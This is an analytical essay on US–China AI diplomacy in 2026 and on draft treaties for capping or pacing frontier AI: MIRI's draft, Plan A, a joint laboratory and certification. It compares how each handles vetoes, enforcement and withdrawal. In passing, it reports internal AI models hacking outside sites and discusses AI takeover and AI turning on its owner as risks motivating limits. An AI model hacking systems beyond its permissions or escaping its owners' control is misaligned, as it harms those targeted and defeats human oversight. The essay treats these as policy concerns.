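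The companies have so far held back only briefly. In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked outside sites. They paused training on their new models and largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic then called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in favour of coordinating to slow down as needed. Neither company began a formal pause. The word "lawful" matters because competition law may forbid rivals to agree to hold back products. A verifiable mechanism that included China would need something like an inspectorate, which neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered.

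### Why the two powers agreed in autumn 2026

One possible reason is that the American lead in capability had narrowed. China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and the United States had likewise become keener on missile limits in the 1960s as the Soviet Union caught up. The timing only partly fits, because Trump and Xi were already discussing a dialogue in May, before that release. The terms don't fit well either, since a leader that feared being overtaken would want a cap, and this agreement caps nothing. In November Bessent was still saying that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

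Recent accidents explain the content much better. The dialogue was only an idea in May and became a formal arrangement after the Hugging Face attack in July. Its main product was a channel for reporting incidents. American officials were also worried about criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models, a danger that does not depend on which country is ahead. Still, this is only one sequence of events, and officials might have formalised the dialogue at the September summit without any accident.

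Trade explains the setting for the AI talks. The officials who negotiate tariffs held the first AI session. The AI items came out in September alongside a longer trade truce, lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, Chinese purchases of American coal and talks about rare earths, as Wu reported. Both presidents wanted results to announce, and an undefined channel for AI incidents was an easy one. Trade may also be why Xi met Trump so soon after the new chip rule, but it does not explain why the two sides chose AI incidents over another harmless subject.

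Domestic politics is the weakest explanation for the AI agreements in particular. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) cites an analyst who thought a deal could help Trump after the Republican losses in the November elections, but that deal was about farm exports. The channel also predates the elections. Xi gained something from showing, as host of a regional summit, that he could work with Washington, but almost any friendly announcement would have shown that.

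Most likely, the two governments discussed the channel because of the accidents and used the trade talks as the occasion to do so. The next few months could test this explanation. The trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027, and Trump and Xi expect to meet in Miami in December. If the truce lapsed but the two governments still staffed the channel and agreed on what counts as an incident, trade would look less important. If they did nothing beyond announcing the channel until the next serious accident, then quickly agreed on rules for it, fear of accidents would look like the main cause.

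## How draft agreements treat leaders and followers

Researchers have gone much further than governments and drafted agreements that would let other states stop an American laboratory. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which a US–China deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two countries build the best models together. Trager and his co-authors designed their certification scheme for a much larger group of states.

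| | MIRI draft | Plan A | Joint laboratory | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | Each government regulates its own companies and bargains with the others | The two governments, by rules still to be written | An international body judges regulators, and each state regulates its companies |
| Who can block a decision | Either of the two | Nobody formally, but each power can threaten the other's newer data centres | Either could withhold money, chips or staff | A state can refuse the standards and lose its certificate |
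| Who gets access | Members keep existing models and use monitored chips | Everyone can use the models and read the training records | Each country gets its own version of one model | Certified states keep their access to markets and chips |
| Who enforces | Members, through inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption | The two powers, by destroying computing power | Nobody, if neither side can do better alone | States that ban imports or withhold chips |
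| If the order changes | The cap stays, and the council can admit a newcomer | The follower catches up by design | National rank stops mattering while the laboratory is the best | Certificates do not depend on rank |

### One cap and two vetoes

The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model, so both the leader and the follower would have to stop training at a scale they already use. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This rule would apply to every member, so a French university would need permission from both Washington and Beijing for a run about 1/300 the size of DeepSeek's.

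Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s can do 10^22 calculations in about a week, so a cluster that small would take about two years to reach the cap on training runs. The draft agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the cap would achieve what takes 81 times as many calculations today.

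The United States and China would have equal power on the Executive Council. Each could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. The head of that body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The drafters admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The United States would keep some of its advantage, since members could continue running their existing models and it has at least seven times as many chips to run them on. But it would lose the chance to extend its lead. China would gain a veto over American development, but it could no longer legally catch up by training a better model. The Soviet Union refused a similar freeze in 1964, although it was not offered such a veto.

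The drafters argue that the United States should consent because of the danger. They consider even a 10 percent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A president who shared their view of the risk might well give up the lead, but one who thought the risk was tiny would have little reason to. The drafters acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

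Most third states would have to follow rules they could not vote on, although the council could invite some of them to its discussions. MIRI replies that no agreement can work without the United States and China. That is reasonable, but it gives a third state little reason to accept Chinese or American control over its own research.

### A rising ceiling and a shrinking lead

Under Plan A, as Gan summarises it, the two powers make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Until the pause, companies keep training stronger models under a shared capability ceiling. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.

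*A short summary of AI 2040* gives its plan an end date because it expects treaties to collapse eventually. Its example is the START treaties, which lasted about thirty years. Hidden chips are another reason to finish on time. The summary expects inspectors to find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and it calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. The five-year pause would also have to pass Gan's test, in which new chips steadily shorten the warning time.

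Under Plan A, data centres that serve customers would keep their users' data private, but those that train models would publish records of everything they did, so a follower could legally copy the leader's methods. The follower would also gain computing power. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, reports that in the scenario the United States has 80 percent of the world's computing power before the deal, China 8 percent and all other countries 12 percent. By 2040 the shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent.

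Plan A thus avoids freezing the follower in second place, but it could weaken the leader's position. Forethought worries that if the deal broke down and a race began, China would be much more likely to win than it is today. Forethought still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by more than it would raise the chance of Chinese domination.

In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, argued that the leader still has reasons to agree. He compares the plan to nuclear non-proliferation, in which a leading power restrained itself to get a deal. Advanced AI could turn on its owner or help a president become a dictator at home, which nuclear weapons are very unlikely to do, so Americans have reasons unrelated to China to want limits.

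In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the United States is probably less likely than China to want a deal, because a country that is ahead tends to think things are going well. China probably believes now that time is on its side, but Kokotajlo expects it to change its mind if it realises that it cannot catch up before superintelligence arrives.

The online essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China's lag in AI would make it want a deal. China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries, and its government may not believe that being eight months behind in AI would be fatal. A Plan A co-author replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but both governments have to want one at the same time. An American lead wide enough to worry Beijing could reassure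 Washington, unless Washington also feared its own AI. Plan A puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

Chip smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted. If Beijing did not know where all of China's smuggled chips were, it could not prove that none were in a secret project. Kokotajlo would either enforce American export controls properly or repeal them, because poorly enforced controls leave the follower with chips it cannot account for.

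The essay's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way in 2031 for AI to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators disagree. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that also covers the United States. The essay argues that governments would hesitate to put their economies at each other's mercy without first agreeing how to resolve such disputes. The author who replied said the team had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better design, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

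Leaving disputes to bargaining also favours whichever state is stronger at the time. A follower might accept that in 2029 if it expected to be much stronger by 2035, but the leader would fear that shift in power.

Both governments would need abilities they do not have now. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan relies on the United States having China's control over industry and on China having American openness to auditors. Publishing training records would help regulators understand what companies were doing but would not give them the legal power to stop it.

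### One laboratory for two rivals

Goldstein and Salib think arms control is a poor template for AI. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else, but giving up advanced AI means losing new medicines and economic growth. AI models are also unusual because copying one costs almost nothing. The leader could end its lead in capability by handing over a file, but the follower could never be sure it had received the leader's best model.

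Their solution is to merge a top laboratory from each country, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek, and give the merged laboratory more money and chips than any competitor. It would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. As long as no other laboratory had a better model, each government would know it was not behind.

The two countries would also divide the computing power for running models roughly equally. If the United States has seven units and China has one, each would get four, and the United States would lose the use of three. American critics reject much smaller concessions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposed any easing of chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It recalled that at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who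 wanted the controls lifted.

The arrangement fails if either country secretly builds something better. This is more of a problem when one country is far ahead, because the leader has more companies that could overtake the joint laboratory. China would need inspectors in Google and Anthropic as well as a share of the laboratory. The United States would have similar worries about Alibaba and Moonshot. Goldstein and Salib would answer that nobody could easily beat a laboratory with both countries' best researchers and the most chips. That could be true for a while, but governments would probably still want the kind of verification that a ban requires.

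The staff could also take what they learned back to a secret national project. A participant in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* raised this problem about a related proposal, under which China and the United States would permanently station officials in each other's laboratories. If the researchers discovered a way to run superintelligence on very little hardware, both governments would know and could use it in secret. Plan A's public records would not prevent this, since they would reveal the discovery to everyone.

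Goldstein and Salib do not say who would manage the laboratory or what would happen if it broke up. After a breakup, both countries would presumably have the same model. Which one was ahead would then depend on where the chips were, much as the location of the uranium plants mattered in 1946.

### What third states would get

The certification scheme relies on import bans and the denial of chips to bring in reluctant states. It borrows partly from the Financial Action Task Force, which puts pressure on countries with weak controls on money laundering by listing them publicly.

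Unlike the other proposals, certification would not depend on a state's rank in AI. A state could rise from tenth place to first without losing its certificate, and a small state could help enforce the rules by closing its market. If the United States refused to join, however, the other members would have to either ban American software, on which many of their companies depend, or make an exception for the country with the most dangerous models. The scheme would therefore work best for bringing other states into an agreement that the leading state had already accepted.

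The MIRI draft offers a similar reward for joining but sets harsher consequences for staying out. Only members could own or operate large numbers of AI chips, and they would try to stop AI development elsewhere. The drafters expect nearly all states to join once the United States and China lead the way. Taiwan could declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspectors without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

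Plan A starts with two governments but brings most major countries into a group called the Consortium within a year or two. Alexander describes the others as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who would get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. But Kokotajlo says the scenario leaves open how much power each country would have. The essay on the missing decision procedures doubts that China would accept a body in which democracies could outvote it. The same fear of being outvoted made the Soviet Union defend its veto in 1946.

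Some third states could try to become competitors instead. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of "bridge powers" could jointly produce frontier models. It puts the European Union's share of the world's computing power at 5 percent, against 75 percent for the United States, so the group would begin far behind. A serious project could still improve its members' negotiating position by giving them an alternative to accepting terms from Washington and Beijing.

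### Who could stop the strongest member

If all these states signed the MIRI draft and the United States then started a forbidden training run, the other members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. The council would probably be unable to act, because its decisions need American consent. The same rule might let a suspected council member block a surprise inspection of its own sites, if approving one counts as a decision that requires consensus. Baruch tried to solve a similar problem by abolishing the veto. The MIRI draft partly addresses it by letting each power keep its own intelligence operations and independently check the other.

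Sanctions would be much more effective against a third state than against the leader. The United States and China could together cut almost any other country off from advanced chips. China alone could restrict minerals that American industry needs, but the leader might finish developing advanced AI before the damage appeared. The leader would probably consent to sanctions because they would threaten it less than anyone else.

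Some American analysts think even this would be unfair to the United States. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that China has avoided the burdens of trade agreements by using its power to deter enforcement, while benefiting from access to markets where courts uphold the rules. On this view, regulations agreed with China would restrain American companies more than Chinese ones.

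The other members could also respond to cheating by withdrawing from the agreement and racing. If the states are evenly matched, this is a serious threat, because the cheater would lose a pause it presumably valued and face an equal competitor. But if the follower is nine months behind and has a seventh of the leader's computing power, its withdrawal barely changes the leader's chances. In Gan's model, a follower that expects less than a third of strategic control does better to keep waiting even after it catches the leader cheating. A leader would readily sign an agreement enforced by the threat of withdrawal, but it would give the follower little protection.

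A power to halt the leader's data centres would do more. In one version, each new chip works only while it receives a code from the rival country. Kokotajlo recognises that someone might hack such a system, so Plan A adds a cruder safeguard. The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, where China could seize them, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada, where the United States could seize them. Staff would presumably destroy the chips before the other side arrived. The host countries would have to accept the risk of a foreign military operation on their territory, but they could ask for money, part ownership and the right to see what the data centres were doing.

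Forethought doubts that either power would use this option in time. In the scenario, computing power grows a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times as fast. A burst that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so a government that spent several days deciding could be too late.

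Nuclear deterrence works because a state that attacks expects retaliation. Under Plan A, the state that has to punish a violation would also expect retaliation, which gives it a reason to do nothing. The damage would be enormous, because the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the strike automatically, which would remove the hesitation but also the chance to correct a false alarm.

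The threat is also weaker against the leader than against the follower. If both sides destroyed their new data centres in 2040, they would return to roughly the computing power they had before the deal. The American advantage over China would rise from less than 2 to 1 back to 10 to 1. China would therefore lose ground in the race by punishing an American violation, while the United States would gain ground by punishing a Chinese one. This imbalance makes the United States more likely to agree to the deal, but it is a serious flaw in joint enforcement.

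*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises nearly the opposite danger, that China might trigger the destruction on purpose because its economy would depend less on AI chips. Which concern is right depends on whether Beijing would care more about the race or about the relative damage to the two economies. Both concerns make China's actions harder to predict.

Kokotajlo replies that acting against a rival's data centres should carry serious consequences, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centres over tariffs. If a project were frightening enough, the rival would act, and if the rival held back, it would presumably have judged the danger tolerable. Kokotajlo's greatest worry is that regulators would judge wrongly, but governments could make the same mistake without a deal, and they would have much less information. Kokotajlo also says that a reasonable alternative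 would be to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Forethought prefers this option because the race would be slower if the agreement broke down. The option would also preserve much more of the American advantage in chips, which might please Washington and put off Beijing.

A third power would complicate the arrangement further. If Europe reached the frontier, it might put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe on its own, so each would have to trust its rival to help.

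*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that needs no agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The main attraction for a follower is that this doesn't require the leader's consent. A leader that believed the threat would also expect to do worse without an agreement, so it might be more willing to sign one. However, Goldstein and Salib note that experts disagree sharply about whether a follower could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war.

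Others want the leader to win first and then set the terms. Rendall and colleagues criticise the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for seeming to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese preventive war, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could give power to a dictator inside the United States. An authority created this way could restrain the follower but would leave no one able to restrain the leader.

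### Loosening the limits and leaving

Governments would want to know before signing how the limits might end. Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which raise a limit on computing power, from termination conditions, which end the agreement permanently. The earlier treaties Finke examined, on subjects from battleships to the ozone layer, mostly set out what happens when a dissatisfied member wants to leave. None named an achievement that would end the treaty.

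A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but companies that expected the limits to lapse could spend the last months preparing to speed up development. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but a government might disagree with it and resent losing control of the decision. Finke recommends a compromise in which the agreement would run for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions under which development could safely continue. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

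Finke puts the American lead in AI capability at about seven months and expects the conditions that states accept to depend on it. The lead in computing power matters too. With seven times as many chips as China, the United States could do seven times as many training runs of the newly permitted size whenever a cap rose. China would therefore have a reason to say that AI was not yet safe, whatever the evidence. Under a consensus rule like MIRI's, it could keep the cap in place indefinitely, and so could the United States if it feared losing its lead.

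Finke's four-month notice period would let members respond to a newcomer as fast as the newcomer could build a frontier data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, although companies plan to take at least 12 months to build the largest new sites. About 70 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods than Finke's. The MIRI draft also gives members about four months to gather their chips.

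The same notice period would protect the leader better than the follower. Either country would have four months to prepare if the other gave notice, but the United States would start the race ahead, while China would start seven months behind with far fewer chips. Negotiators could correct this by letting the follower resume development as soon as the leader gave notice, while the leader waited until the follower had caught up. The earlier rough estimate of catch-up time implies a wait of about nine months for a seven-month lag. The leader would then have to give up its whole lead in capability to leave the agreement, so it would be unlikely to sign unless it feared the race more than it feared coming second.
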